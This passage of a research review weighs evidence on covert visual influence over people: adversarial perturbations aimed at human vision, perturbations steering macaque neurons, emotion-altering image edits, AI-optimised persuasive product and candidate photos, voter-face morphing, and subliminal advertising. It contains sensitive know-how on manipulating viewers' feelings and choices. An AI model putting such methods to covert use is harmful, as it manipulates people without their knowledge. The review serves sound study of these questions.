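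The argument is sound as a claim that effective perturbations exist. The successes already recorded would stand even if researchers had a perfect model of human vision, though such a model might not add many more. The remaining gap could mean that the current model fails to capture some human weaknesses, or that people are harder to mislead than the network, which a better model would predict. The researchers acknowledge that robust models may also predict changes that have no effect on people, and that some effects may be peculiar to individuals.

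Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in their review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, take the opposite position. An ordinary network will label a photograph of bananas "crocodile" after an alteration that changes no pixel value by more than 1 per cent of the brightness range. They believe that no alteration that small could make a person do the same, and call this the crocodile conjecture. Their main reason is that people rely heavily on shape to recognise objects, and a tiny change cannot significantly alter an object's outline. They concede that, strictly speaking, the answer is unknown.

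Under their strict definition of an adversarial example, a tiny change must be able to move any picture that people normally classify correctly into any category chosen in advance. This excludes pictures that are already hard to recognise, ambiguous pictures such as the drawing that looks like both a duck and a rabbit, and visual illusions, which depend on particular arrangements of shapes. It also excludes the 2018 experiment, in which people were right only about 75 per cent of the time before any attack and chose between similar things such as cats and dogs.

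Wichmann and Geirhos write that they would love to be proven wrong, and they specify a test that could do so. People would look directly at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". No value could change by more than 1 per cent of the range, or about 2.5 levels, which corresponds to a pixel budget of at most 3.9.

The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues comes close to this test in some respects. Its program started from arbitrary photographs and aimed for a target chosen in advance, and its participants had 200 milliseconds to look. But the main result used almost eight times the budget the conjecture allows. Even the budget of 9, where targeting first passed 10 per cent, is more than twice the conjecture's limit. So none of their results with the best model refutes the conjecture.

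Most of the apparent conflict is about what counts as a small change. Wichmann and Geirhos call a change small if it is about the size that fools an ordinary network, while Gaziv and colleagues call it small if a random change of the same size would not disturb recognition. The definition matters because, as Wichmann and Geirhos point out, a large enough change can trivially turn bananas into a crocodile by replacing one picture with the other. Somewhere between a 1 per cent change and full replacement, fooling the viewer becomes redrawing the picture, and the two groups place that boundary at different points.

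Their one factual disagreement is over what a much better model would find below a budget of about 4. The lower-bound argument allows for strong effects there, while the conjecture rules out at least a complete change of category. Wichmann and Geirhos do not say what share of "crocodile" answers would count against them, so a weak result could restart the argument over definitions.

The conjecture matters less for hidden persuasion than it may seem, because a campaign that wants a face to look a little more trustworthy does not need anyone to mistake it for something else. Veerabadran and colleagues found a small bias at a pixel limit of 2, which is within the 1 per cent limit, and that bias could be real even if the conjecture is true.

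### Searching for a better model of the viewer

More adversarial training may not produce the better models expected in the lower-bound argument. In 2026, Reznik and colleagues tested people on pictures designed to make four robust classifiers disagree. Among 17 other robust models, they found no sign that the more robust ones agreed better with people, and larger models did no better either. The four classifiers did no better on pictures about which all ten viewers agreed, matching those viewers 45 to 55 per cent of the time. A classifier could still score well on pictures designed this way. In a simulation, one that correctly captured people's choices scored 86 to 88 per cent even on pictures designed to expose its errors.

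Reznik and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial training controls a network's behaviour only within a small distance of real photographs. Further away, the network gets no training on where people would draw the line between a lion and a race car. The main result of the 2023 experiment came from perturbations well outside that distance, with ten times the budget used in training. They still worked, which Gaziv and colleagues note was not guaranteed.

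The two findings are compatible. To mislead people, an attacker needs only some changes that affect the model and the viewer in the same way, so the model can still be wrong about many other pictures. Reznik and colleagues also point out that a partial match between model and person can produce an effect that carries over from one to the other.

Another approach is to train the model on the answers of the people it is supposed to imitate. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated about 20,000 ambiguous handwritten digits, such as a shape between a 3 and a 7, and collected about 117,000 judgements from 246 people. Training a network on the group's answers made its predictions of those judgements about 20 percentage points more accurate. Further training on one person's answers added about 5 points, and improved predictions for all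 but five participants. The team then used pairs of these personal models to generate digits intended to make two particular people disagree. These digits caused disagreement more often than randomly chosen images did.

This is evidence that perception differs from person to person in ways that a program can learn from a few hundred answers. It also complicates the argument from scale, because a picture that pushes one viewer towards "3" may push another towards "7". Over a large audience, such effects would partly cancel unless each viewer received a personal version. However, the study used newly generated, openly ambiguous images, so it does not show how much a personal model would strengthen the effect of a small change to a clear photograph.

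### Recordings from macaques

A model can also be fitted to the brain itself. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, worked with three macaques that had electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that recognises objects. Researchers often use this area in monkeys as a stand-in for human vision because of how it is organised. Each recording site picked up the combined activity of several neighbouring neurons.

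Each experiment took two days. On the first, the team recorded a monkey's responses to more than 10,000 photographs, each shown twice. Overnight, a computer fitted a robust model to predict how some of the most reliable sites, typically ten, would respond to new pictures. It then computed perturbations for photographs not used in the fitting, meant to raise the activity of one site or a chosen combination of sites without changing anything else. On the second day, the team showed the monkey the original and perturbed photographs and compared the responses.

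Across four experiments, activity moved in the chosen direction by an average of 2.7 standard deviations, measured against each site's usual variation from one photograph to another. Four standard deviations cover nearly the whole range of normal responses. One site that normally produced between 54 and 294 spikes a second, depending on the picture, reached an average of 514 when the program targeted it.

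The average may overstate how well the method works. In three of the four experiments, the team tested the eight combinations that the model predicted would be easiest to shift and the two it predicted would be hardest. Downward shifts were generally weaker in preliminary work, and the team concentrated on increases. The model also tended to predict larger shifts than the team measured.

Activity also changed in unwanted directions. For a single picture, the intended shift was about 2.6 times the size of these side effects, which were roughly one standard deviation. The side effects varied from picture to picture and partly cancelled, so the ratio rose to 4.9 when the team averaged over several pictures. If later stages of the brain also combine their input over a second or two, they may respond mainly to the intended shift. Some side effects seem unavoidable, because when the researchers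 used the model to search for a perturbation with none, they could not find one that worked.

#### Why each picture needs its own perturbation

The team also used its model to test whether a single fixed perturbation, added to any picture, could produce a chosen shift. The model predicted a net effect of zero over many pictures, because the same change in pixels can have opposite effects in different surroundings. For example, a small bright patch might strengthen a site's response to one photograph by completing the edge of an ear, and weaken its response to another by breaking up the outline of a hand.

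This was a prediction from the model, and the recordings tested only perturbations made for individual pictures. If it is right, one hidden pattern laid over a whole film or news feed would not have a consistent effect. A program would have to analyse each picture and compute a new perturbation for it, which in a video means every frame or at least every shot.

#### Sequences that imitate eye movements

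One part of the study is closer to video. People and monkeys explore a scene by moving their eyes several times a second, each time bringing a different part of it to the centre of vision. To imitate this, the researchers photographed twelve everyday scenes with a smartphone and cut eight pieces out of each. The monkey kept its gaze still while the eight pieces appeared one after another, each for about 180 milliseconds with a 20-millisecond gap, for 1.6 seconds in total. The program had perturbed every piece towards the same goal.

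The team chose eleven goals so that the results, plotted side by side as columns, would form the letters of the MIT logo. The measured activity formed a recognisable version of it. Shifts averaged 2.9 standard deviations, close to the 3.2 the team found in a comparative analysis using ordinary separate pictures. Showing related images in a rapid stream therefore does not eliminate the effect.

Real video would be harder. The pieces were still photographs, with no movement within a scene, and the program was given in advance exactly what would fall on the centre of the monkey's gaze at each moment. Someone broadcasting a video does not know where each viewer is looking, and a perturbation computed for one point of gaze may fail at another. The researchers suggest that augmented-reality glasses could deliver perturbations to a person if the system receives each image early enough to alter it.

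#### From neural activity to judgement

The study measured the monkeys' neural activity but not their judgements. The monkeys earned water just by keeping their eyes on a dot. They did not report what they saw, choose between objects or show a preference, and the team left the effect on perception and behaviour to future work.

The researchers judged the altered pictures nearly imperceptible by looking at them, without a formal test, while McNeal and Ratan Murty describe the same study's pictures as perceptible. If the changes are almost invisible, many patterns of activity in this part of the brain may correspond to the same experience, so even a large shift in activity could leave a viewer's judgement unchanged. Alternatively, the shift might pass on to areas such as the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and have an effect there without changing what the viewer sees. Gaziv and colleagues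 raise this second possibility as speculation about future medical uses.

Anyone who tried this on the public would also lack the neural recordings that made it work. The team used implanted electrodes to fit its model to each animal's neurons, and controlled about ten sites in a region of some 10 million neurons. Even in a simulation where a copy of the model stood in for the monkey, fitting errors reduced the method's precision fivefold. An attacker with only a general model of human vision would have to rely on whatever viewers' brains have in common.

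## Image edits aimed at feelings and choices

Editing a picture can influence people without changing what they think it shows. Warmer light may make a hotel room more inviting, and a slightly broader smile may make a candidate more likeable. The perturbation experiments measured whether people named the wrong animal or picked the more cat-like copy. Researchers trying to change how people feel about a picture, or which of two pictures they choose, have mostly used semantic edits, which change what the picture depicts.

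### Three ways to make a picture less stirring

Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025), in *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media*, tried to help people spend less time on social media by toning down its pictures. They described feelings on two scales common in psychology, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Earlier research had linked heavier use to pleasant content and, more strongly, to exciting content, so the team aimed for neutral valence and the lowest possible arousal.

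The team trained a neural network on 20,460 pictures that people had already rated for valence and arousal. On pictures held back from training, its predictions missed the human ratings by about 0.11 for valence and 0.12 for arousal, on scales from 0 to 1. The team then built three editing methods that each change a picture until the network predicts feelings closer to the target.

The simplest method adjusts only settings that apply to the whole picture, such as brightness, contrast and colour. It searches for the settings p that minimise

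w₁ · (1 − similarity(I, T(I, p))) + w₂ · ‖target − R(T(I, p))‖²

I is the original picture, T(I, p) is the edited one, and R gives the valence and arousal that the network predicts for the edited picture. The first term penalises edits that change what the picture seems to be about, as measured by a second network, and the second penalises any remaining distance from the target feelings. Raising w₂ makes the edits stronger.

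Style optimisation splits the picture into a code for its content and a code for its style, then changes only the style code. In practice this mostly alters the colours.

The diffusion method redraws the scene using a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. The program computes which noise would have produced the original photograph and runs the generator again from there. At every step, a caption of the original steers the result towards the same scene, while the emotion network steers it towards calm and neutral feelings. The new picture can have a different facial expression, outfit or background.

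All three methods follow gradients, as perturbation programs do, but they differ in the changes they can make. A perturbation program can change each of 150,000 values separately, but only by a few levels. The diffusion method isn't limited to such small changes, but its generator tends to produce images that look like photographs.

### What raters felt

Fifty-six people recruited online rated twelve photographs of people, faces, animals and landscapes. Each person saw every photograph in five versions: the original, a greyscale copy and a copy edited by each of the three methods. They looked at each picture for at least five seconds, then rated their feelings and the picture's quality. The table gives the statistically significant differences from the original as Cohen's d.

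| Version | Valence | Arousal | Perceived quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | −0.43 | −0.68 | −0.71 |
| Whole-picture settings | not significant | not significant | −0.64 |
| Style | −0.42 | not significant | −0.72 |
| Diffusion | +1.51 | −0.45 | not significant |

People found the original images slightly unpleasant on average, so moving them towards neutral meant making them more pleasant. Only the diffusion method did this, and it also lowered arousal without a significant loss of quality. Its effect size (d = 1.51) is very large, partly because each person's score is an average of twelve ratings.

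Turning pictures greyscale lowered arousal at least as much as the diffusion method did, so an edit can change feelings without changing the objects in a picture. But removing colour is one of the most obvious edits, and people rated the pictures lower for it.

The other two methods failed, although the emotion network had predicted in the team's technical tests that they would shift feelings more than the diffusion method. People saw the damage to the pictures but did not become calmer. Reznik and colleagues found a similar gap between networks and viewers with pictures of animals and objects.

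### A feed of edited posts

The team then tested whether calmer pictures would make people leave a social media feed sooner. It registered its hypotheses in advance, kept 188 participants after checks for attention and technical faults, and could analyse data from 182 of them. Participants saw original posts, greyscale posts or posts edited by the diffusion method, with about 60 people in each group.

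The pictures came from Instagram influencers who post about fitness and travel. The researchers kept the 268 of 812 candidates on which the diffusion method had produced a visible change without obvious faults. This selection made the edits more likely to have an effect than they would be in an ordinary feed. After 30 seconds, participants could press a button to switch to a second feed of unedited posts. Browsing ended after five minutes in total, so participants could spend between 30 and 300 seconds in the first feed.

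The edits made no significant difference to that time (p = 0.87), and the type of feed accounted for about 0.1 per cent of the variation in it. Participants who saw edited posts did not report significantly different valence or arousal from those who saw the originals. The diffusion method had changed people's ratings of single pictures, but the team detected no such change when participants reported their feelings once, after a whole feed.

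The result doesn't rule out small effects, because a study with groups of 60 will usually detect a difference of d = 0.5 but will miss one of 0.2 about four times in five. Gebhardt and colleagues regard the idea that image edits shorten browsing by changing how people feel as untested rather than disproved, because a single rating per person, compared between different groups, is a crude measure. Five minutes in an artificial feed is also a poor substitute for months of ordinary use, which field experiments on real platforms can cover.

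One pattern did appear in an unplanned analysis. Among the 171 people who switched feeds before time ran out, those with edited posts left sooner than those with originals (d = −0.44, p = 0.037). This result is worth testing in another experiment but is too weak to rely on. The analysis excluded the eleven people who stayed for the full five minutes, of whom six had seen the diffusion edits, four the greyscale posts and only one the originals. Excluding them lowered the average time mainly in the edited groups, which may have produced part of the pattern. Greyscale posts showed nearly the same pattern (d = −0.38), so the analysis doesn't support the idea that the semantic edits had a special emotional influence.

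The edits were easy to see beside the originals. The program made people look older or less conventionally attractive, covered more of their bodies, changed their expressions or removed them from the picture. It sometimes changed their apparent skin colour, which the researchers attribute to patterns in the ratings used for training. Participants saw only one version of each post, so they could not compare the two. They rated the edited feed's quality about as highly as the original's, but the team did not test whether they could tell that the pictures were edited.

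Gebhardt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could reverse their method's target to raise arousal and keep people scrolling, but they did not test this. Their diffusion method took about 69 seconds per picture, which is too slow to edit a feed as someone scrolls, although a platform could edit the pictures beforehand.

### Hotels, houses, products and job candidates

Semantic edits had a much clearer effect when people had to make a choice. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on vision-language models, AI systems that interpret pictures and text and can shop or search on a person's behalf. It also reports three choice experiments with 154 people in total.

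The researchers took 100 pictures for each of four tasks: buying a product, buying a house, hiring a candidate and booking a hotel. An image generator first edited each picture following a plain instruction, such as to make a hotel space more appealing to travellers while keeping its structure unchanged. A program then refined the instruction over up to 30 rounds. In each round, an AI model compared versions or criticised the current instruction, and the program used its comments to write the next one. The researchers tried three such search procedures, none of them guided by human preferences.

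In the first human experiment, 64 people each made 30 choices between two pictures, which could be originals or have either the plain or the optimised edit. Depending on the search procedure, people chose originals 29 to 30 per cent of the time they appeared, plain edits 56 to 62 per cent and optimised edits 62 to 68 per cent. Someone who ignored the edits would choose each kind about half the time. Most of the perturbation experiments compared two copies of one photograph, but these pairs showed different items, such as two hotels, so real differences between the items could also affect the choice.

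Cherep and colleagues' regression also gives the rates for direct choices between an original and an optimised picture. For the last column, 40 other people judged pairs after an AI model had tried, in three passes, to even out irrelevant differences such as lighting and background.

| Task | Chose the optimised picture | Chose it after evening out |
|---|---|---|
| Job candidates | 83% | 58% |
| Houses | 76% | 57% |
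| Hotels | 72% | 57% |
| Products | 66% | 50% |

The average across the tasks is about 74 per cent, 24 points above chance. It falls to about 55 per cent when another program evens out the two pictures by removing features from one or copying them to the other, so much of the advantage depended on those features.

Anyone could see these edits. The program added velvet armchairs, indoor trees and well-dressed guests to hotels. It made houses look as if they had been photographed at dusk with the lights on, added stone paths and pools, and removed power lines. It put job candidates in suits and offices and made them smile. It moved products from plain backgrounds into kitchens and gardens. Cherep and colleagues contrast these edits with adversarial perturbations.

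People could still recognise the item behind the edit. In a separate test, two people tried to match each original with its optimised version, and both failed on only 11 of the 400 pairs. But the edits could change details that matter to the choice. A buyer has a good reason to prefer a house with a pool, and an employer may take a suit as a sign of judgement. The researchers accept that some of the shift was rational. Outside the experiment, a seller who added a pool to the picture would be lying about the house, and the influence would come from the false information. The choices were also hypothetical, with no money at stake.

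The fine-tuning seems to have affected the AI models' choices more than people's. When nine models compared the final pictures from the three procedures, they chose those from the weakest procedure only 13 to 31 per cent of the time. Fifty people making the same kind of comparison chose the three sets at nearly equal rates of 52, 51 and 48 per cent. The experiment could have missed small differences, but not a gap as large as the models'. People responded to attractive pictures, and the program found little else that swayed them. Among people, the plain instruction had already achieved most of the gain over the originals, and only one of the three procedures added a statistically significant amount.

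### A voter's own face in the candidate's photograph

In the 2000s, researchers tested whether a less visible edit could affect political preferences. Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008), in *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, started from the finding that people are drawn to others who resemble them. They used morphing software to blend each voter's face into a candidate's photograph, so that the candidate looked slightly more like the voter.

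Bailenson and colleagues ran three experiments over three years. According to Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them*, one used Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, the candidates for governor of Florida in 2006, and another used George W. Bush and John Kerry. The last used eight politicians who might have run for president in 2008, some much better known than others. The researchers put the number of voters at more than 1,000, but a news report from Stanford, where they worked, mentions about 600.

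The researchers concluded that voters decide partly on facial similarity, even in high-profile elections. According to Stanford, the resemblance was enough to win over people who did not know the candidates well or did not fully share their party or positions. In-Mind's *The Surprising Effect of Facial Appearance on Political Decision-Making* likewise reports the effect among independents and people with weak party ties in the second experiment. It predicts more influence in local and regional races, where voters may know little about the candidates' policies, than on opinions of a national figure such as Nicolas Sarkozy. Good Authority called the findings interesting but said they also showed important limits on how much a candidate's appearance can affect votes and election results.

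Nobody swayed by a blended photograph could tell that it was a blend, according to Stanford. This is the closest example here to the feared scenario, since the edit was hard to recognise and shifted a political preference. However, the software changed the shape of the face, including features that people normally use to judge one another, rather than hiding a pattern in the pixels. Voters saw the altered features but did not realise where they had come from. The claim also covers only the people who were swayed, so it does not show how many others spotted the blend and discounted it.

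The three experiments gave consistent results across different candidates, though the same team ran all of them. The researchers recorded what voters told them, not how those voters later voted. A campaign that copied the method would need a photograph of every voter it wanted to influence and a way to show each of them a different picture. A single poster would not give the same advantage, because one face cannot resemble every voter's. The campaign would also risk voters noticing the change if they knew the candidate's real face well.

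### Pictures made to excite a network

Some researchers have tried to influence emotion more directly by generating pictures that strongly activate a neural network or a model of the brain. Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, generated pictures aimed at the amygdala but tested them only in simulation. Gaziv and colleagues had speculated that altered pictures might affect this part of the brain.

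They used brain scans of 20 people who had watched the film *500 Days of Summer*. A network trained to recognise the emotional content of scenes converted frames of the film into 4,096 numbers each. The researchers then fitted a model for each person that predicted amygdala activity from those numbers. The correlation between predicted and measured activity averaged 0.046, which means the models explained about 0.2 per cent of the variation. For early visual areas, the correlation was 0.217. The amygdala models captured very little of the activity, although noise in brain scans would keep even a perfect model's correlation well below 1.

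Jang and Kragel then used an image generator to search for pictures that would raise the predicted activity as much as possible, with a separate set for each of four parts of the amygdala. From the models' responses, a classifier identified the part a picture targeted about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for pictures aimed at random groups of measurement points. This shows that the models' responses differ between the four parts. The scans came from an existing database and cover only the time people spent watching the film. Jang and Kragel did not show anyone the generated pictures, so the study contains no evidence that these pictures affect the amygdala, feelings or decisions.

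Marczak-Czajka, Redgrave and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of human emotional reactions to visual stimuli*, showed people generated pictures. To make each picture, their program started from a grey square with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to increase activity in one layer of an image classifier. It made five pictures for each of 144 layers. The results were dream-like patterns with no recognisable objects. In an online study, 150 people each rated 48 of the pictures for valence and arousal, on scales from 0 to 100.

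Patterns from some layers scored significantly above or below the neutral value of 50. With 144 layers and two scales, a few such results could be due to chance, but arousal also varied with the patterns' visible properties. Hue and two measures of clutter were the significant predictors in a statistical model that explained 37 per cent of the variation in arousal between layers. The same properties explained almost none of the variation in valence. For some layers the ratings split into two groups, as if the same pattern had excited some people and calmed others.

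This is the best evidence here that a picture can change how people say they feel without any recognisable content. It fits the greyscale result, where removing colour lowered arousal. But the patterns were plainly visible and filled the whole picture. The study didn't test faint versions laid over ordinary photographs, and a change in mood ratings doesn't show that people would change their beliefs about a candidate or their decisions to buy.

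### How to test a perturbation on trust

None of these studies added a small perturbation to a portrait and measured whether the person in it seemed more trustworthy, more attractive or more worth voting for. Elsayed and colleagues described in 2018 how an attacker might make such a picture. To test one, researchers would limit the change to each pixel to about 2, which most people probably miss, and show each participant only one version of the portrait, as a news report would. A comparison group would see the portrait with the same perturbation mirrored or turned upside down. With one rating per person, each group would need about 1,600 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.1. Asking people to choose between two copies would take far fewer participants, but would again pose a question that voters never face.

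Existing results suggest that with an ordinary network, the program would probably raise the trust score without affecting viewers, much as the whole-picture and style edits produced the intended output from the emotion network without calming anyone. With a robust model, it would be more likely to alter features that people use to judge trust, such as the corners of the mouth or the shape of the eyes. The perturbation would then be a small semantic edit, and would work for the same reason a retouched photograph does.

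A persuader could also just use the retouched photograph. People in the feed study and the face-blending experiments did not see the original beside the edited picture, and most viewers of an advertisement or a news photograph don't either. This makes a moderate semantic edit easy to miss, even with no limit on how much the pixels change. A perturbation would have a clear advantage only when viewers know the subject well enough to notice a changed face, and it would then have to influence them without changing any feature they recognise.

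## Subliminal messages in film, advertising and audio tapes

Since the 1950s, broadcasters and psychologists have tested whether messages can sway people who never notice them, using words flashed too fast to read and voices too quiet to hear. Unlike perturbations, these messages have an ordinary meaning, such as the name of a drink. Many of the tests measured what people bought, chose or drank.

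### The cinema in Fort Lee

In September 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, told reporters in New York that he had found a way to advertise invisibly. He claimed to have tested it for six weeks at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, where his machine had supposedly flashed "Eat Popcorn" or "Drink Coke" for a third of a millisecond every five seconds during the film. Rogers (1992) describes a news release in which Vicary put the number of unwitting viewers at 45,699. He said popcorn sales had risen by about 58 per cent and Coca-Cola sales by 18 per cent. The BBC's *Does subliminal advertising actually work?* reverses the two percentages, and Vicary never published a study that could settle the matter.

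The news spread quickly. *The Subliminal Scares* (Elliston, 1997) reports that Congressman William Dawson warned in October that the technique would suit a totalitarian government. In November the broadcasters' association asked its 300 member stations not to use it for the time being. Britain and Australia banned it outright. *A virtual social H‐bomb* (Fullerton, 2010) reviewed accounts from the time and concluded that many reactions were wildly overblown because of the fearful intellectual climate in the United States. The wider public may have been calmer. In a May 1958 survey, about 42 per cent of people had heard of subliminal advertising. Half of those thought it ethical, and 69 per cent said they would watch a programme that used it.

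Vicary soon began to play down his invention. In January 1958 he demonstrated it to members of Congress and the head of the broadcasting regulator, using the message "Eat Popcorn", and told them it was "a very weak persuader". The cinema's manager had told the trade paper *Motion Picture Daily* that the messages had no impact, according to B&T. *Subliminal Messages*, a textbook chapter (Vokey, 2013), reports that sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola did not rise when an independent company ran a controlled test of the machine. In a 1962 interview, Vicary admitted that he had done only the research he needed to file a patent and that his amount of data was "too small to be meaningful".

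Broadcasters also ran tests. In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed "Call Now" 352 times during a popular Sunday programme, and nobody called. When asked to guess the message, about 500 viewers wrote in, and none guessed correctly. Almost half said the programme had made them hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about the popcorn. In a televised test that De Fleur and Petranoff published in 1959, hidden messages did not work, but a week of ordinary, eye-catching advertisements raised sales by 282 per cent.

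The belief Vicary had created persisted after his admission. Vokey writes that by the 1980s, over 80 per cent of Americans had heard of subliminal advertising, and roughly 70 per cent of those thought it increased sales.

### Messages below two thresholds

The early failures are weaker evidence against hidden influence than they appear, because viewers' eyes probably never picked up Vicary's messages, which would then have failed even if hidden influence is possible. The photographs in the 2018 perturbation experiment stayed on screen for at least 63 milliseconds, about 190 times as long as one of his flashes.

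Vokey distinguishes the subjective threshold, at which people feel they are only guessing about what they saw or heard, from the lower objective threshold, below which their guesses are no better than chance. He finds no compelling evidence that the meaning of anything below the objective threshold affects people, and he places both Vicary's flashes and the messages on self-help tapes well below it.

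Between the two thresholds, people can do better than they think. In an experiment published in 1898, Sidis showed people cards so far away that they saw only a blur or a spot. They believed they were guessing, but they named the characters on the cards correctly more often than expected by chance. This closely resembles the choices between cat-like and truck-like pictures, which also felt arbitrary to participants.

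Vokey finds no convincing evidence that such effects extend much beyond more accurate guessing in forced choices. He also suspects that some people noticed more than they reported, and a few trials like that would be enough to produce the effect. The works he cites in support were published in 1992 or earlier, so his conclusion does not cover the later experiments on drinks.

### Self-help tapes with swapped labels

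By the early 1990s, Americans were buying about $50 million worth of subliminal self-help tapes a year. The hidden suggestions were supposed to produce anything from weight loss to better bowling scores, and many customers said the tapes worked. In *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues (1991) tested whether the hidden words caused the benefits customers reported.

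The researchers recruited 237 people who wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem and gave them commercial tapes to use daily for a month, as the manufacturers advised. Some people who thought they had a memory tape were listening to a self-esteem tape, and vice versa. If the hidden words worked, memory would improve most in people whose tape contained the memory suggestions, whatever its label. If any improvement came from belief, it would depend on the label instead.

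Neither kind of tape produced its claimed effect in any of the trial's three replications. Memory and self-esteem scores rose among participants as a whole. Greenwald and colleagues called this a placebo effect, but everyone had a tape, so practice on the tests could also have contributed. More than a third of participants believed they had improved in the area named on the label. Deseret News reported on related work at the University of California, Santa Cruz, where one of the researchers was based. Volunteers given "self-esteem" tapes were almost three times as likely as those given "memory" tapes to say that their self-esteem had improved, but listening had not affected results on any of the 14 tests.

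The trial was large enough to detect a benefit that buyers would notice. With the tapes split evenly, a simple comparison of 237 people will usually detect a difference of about d = 0.36, but it could miss a much smaller one. In Skeptical Inquirer (1999), the psychologists Epley, Savitsky and Kachelski argued that some subliminal methods work, but even they excluded self-help tapes, backward messages in music and words hidden in pictures because research had convincingly shown that these do not work.

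The swapped labels also explain why sincere testimonials are poor evidence of hidden influence. Someone who has read that an image or recording contains a secret message may feel an effect only because they read about it, as the Canadian viewers apparently did.

### Drink brands and thirst

Most early studies of subliminal advertising measured a choice, and some reported that hidden messages influenced it. Trappey's 1996 meta-analysis, which combined their results, found an average correlation of about 0.06 between hidden messages and choices, so the messages accounted for less than half a per cent of the variation in what people chose.

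In *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) suspected that a hidden brand name might have more influence on people who already wanted what it offered. In their first experiment, they flashed "Lipton Ice", the name of an iced tea, 25 times while participants worked on a visual task. A control group saw "Npeic Tol", a meaningless string with nearly the same letters, so that any difference would come from the name rather than the flashing. Participants then imagined choosing between Lipton Ice and a common mineral water. The hidden name made people more likely to choose the iced tea, and more inclined to drink it, but only if they were thirsty.

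Hidden pictures have produced a similar pattern. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) flashed smiling or frowning faces before offering people a drink. After the smiles, thirsty participants poured and drank more, and in a second study they were willing to pay more. Frowns had the opposite effect. Participants reported no change in their feelings, so asking about their mood would not have revealed the influence. The experiment measured actual drinking, which is stronger evidence than a hypothetical choice, but the faces changed how much people drank of something they already wanted.

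Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, tested the brand effect under conditions closer to ordinary shopping. In their first study, hidden brand names affected thirsty people's purchase intentions even when a weaker brand competed with the market leader. In the second, they affected thirsty people's choices in a simulated shop. The third study used the same design as the second but added a 15-minute wait between the hidden name and the choice, and no effect appeared. This does not prove that the delay removed the effect, because two similar studies can also differ by chance. But shoppers who see an advertisement at home usually wait longer than 15 minutes before choosing a product, and the researchers concluded that the result casts doubt on subliminal persuasion in the marketplace.

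Even the immediate effect may not be reliable. *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, a 2024 conference abstract by Huestegge, describes two attempts to replicate it. The first, with 230 people, compared high and low thirst and found some signs that the hidden brand name worked. The second made all 146 participants as thirsty as possible, when the effect should be strongest, and found no effect. This counts against a large effect but doesn't rule out a modest one. If half the participants were shown the brand name, the second experiment would usually have detected a rise in the brand's share of choices from 50 to about 73 per cent, but could easily have missed a rise to 60.

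There is also some doubt about whether the brand names were hidden. Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013), in *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, point out that the earlier advertising experiments relied on asking people what they had noticed or to identify the hidden word. Both methods can miss partial awareness. Someone who catches "Lip" or a familiar word shape may be unable to name the brand but still have seen enough to favour it. This matters a great deal when the results are used to argue that completely invisible changes can influence people, though it hardly matters to an advertiser, since a half-seen name could sell as well as an unseen one.

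The influence may also be easy to resist. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues flashed "7-up" or "Nestea" for 17 milliseconds to some of 173 students. The researchers warned half of those who saw a brand name that a hidden message was coming and that such messages can affect behaviour. The warning protected them, although they could not have known which drink the message favoured. The choice was hypothetical and the sample was divided among several conditions, so the finding needs a larger test. If it holds, a campaign of hidden messages would become much less effective once the public heard about it.

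Recent work has moved towards influences that people can see. *In Visceral Control* (2025) examined when states such as hunger strengthen or block priming. In one of its examples, hungry people exposed to the colour orange changed their choices of food products but not of other products. This again links the effect to a need people feel when choosing, although the orange background was visible rather than subliminal.

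### How long the effect lasts

Greenwald, who had led the tape trial, went on to study hidden words with Draine and Abrams. In 1996 they presented what the University of Washington (1996) called the first reproducible method of showing subliminal influence. The hidden word, or prime, had to appear no more than a tenth of a second before a visible word, and people had to respond to the visible word under time pressure. Greenwald, who considered unconscious processing fast but unsophisticated, thought earlier researchers had failed because their experiments lacked these conditions.

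Familiar images may have longer-lasting effects. Muscarella and colleagues flashed the logos of five well-known brands, including McDonald's and Nike, before strings of letters that people had to classify as words or nonsense. For 24 people, the logo appeared for 17 milliseconds between patterns of random dots, which made it barely visible. For another 28, it appeared for 34 milliseconds with no dots afterwards, and they could see it consciously. The table shows how many milliseconds faster people recognised a word when it matched the logo, either as the brand's name or as a related word, such as "hamburger" after the McDonald's logo.

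| Time from logo to word | Barely visible logo, brand name | Barely visible logo, related word | Visible logo, brand name | Visible logo, related word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 seconds | 55 | 21 | 37 | 19 |
| 1 second | 39 | 6 (not significant) | 36 | 20 |
| 5 seconds | 26 | 12 (not significant) | 35 | 13 (not significant) |

A barely visible logo still helped people recognise the brand's name five seconds later, and the researchers report that logos could influence responses at that interval even when people were not conscious of them. The logos' effect on related words was significant only at the shortest interval, although the study did not find a statistically reliable decline over time. But each of the five logos appeared 72 times over the session, and reading "MCDONALD'S" a fortieth of a second faster is very different from deciding to eat there.

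A few experiments have found effects lasting much longer. Muscarella and colleagues describe one by Capa and colleagues, in which hidden words about studying made students work harder at a difficult task for 25 minutes, but only when visible positive words accompanied them. In another, Pessiglione and colleagues paired hidden symbols with visible wins and losses of one pound. Participants gradually learned to favour the symbols paired with wins, and still rated them higher at the end of the experiment. In both experiments, the hidden stimulus gained its value by being paired with something people could see.

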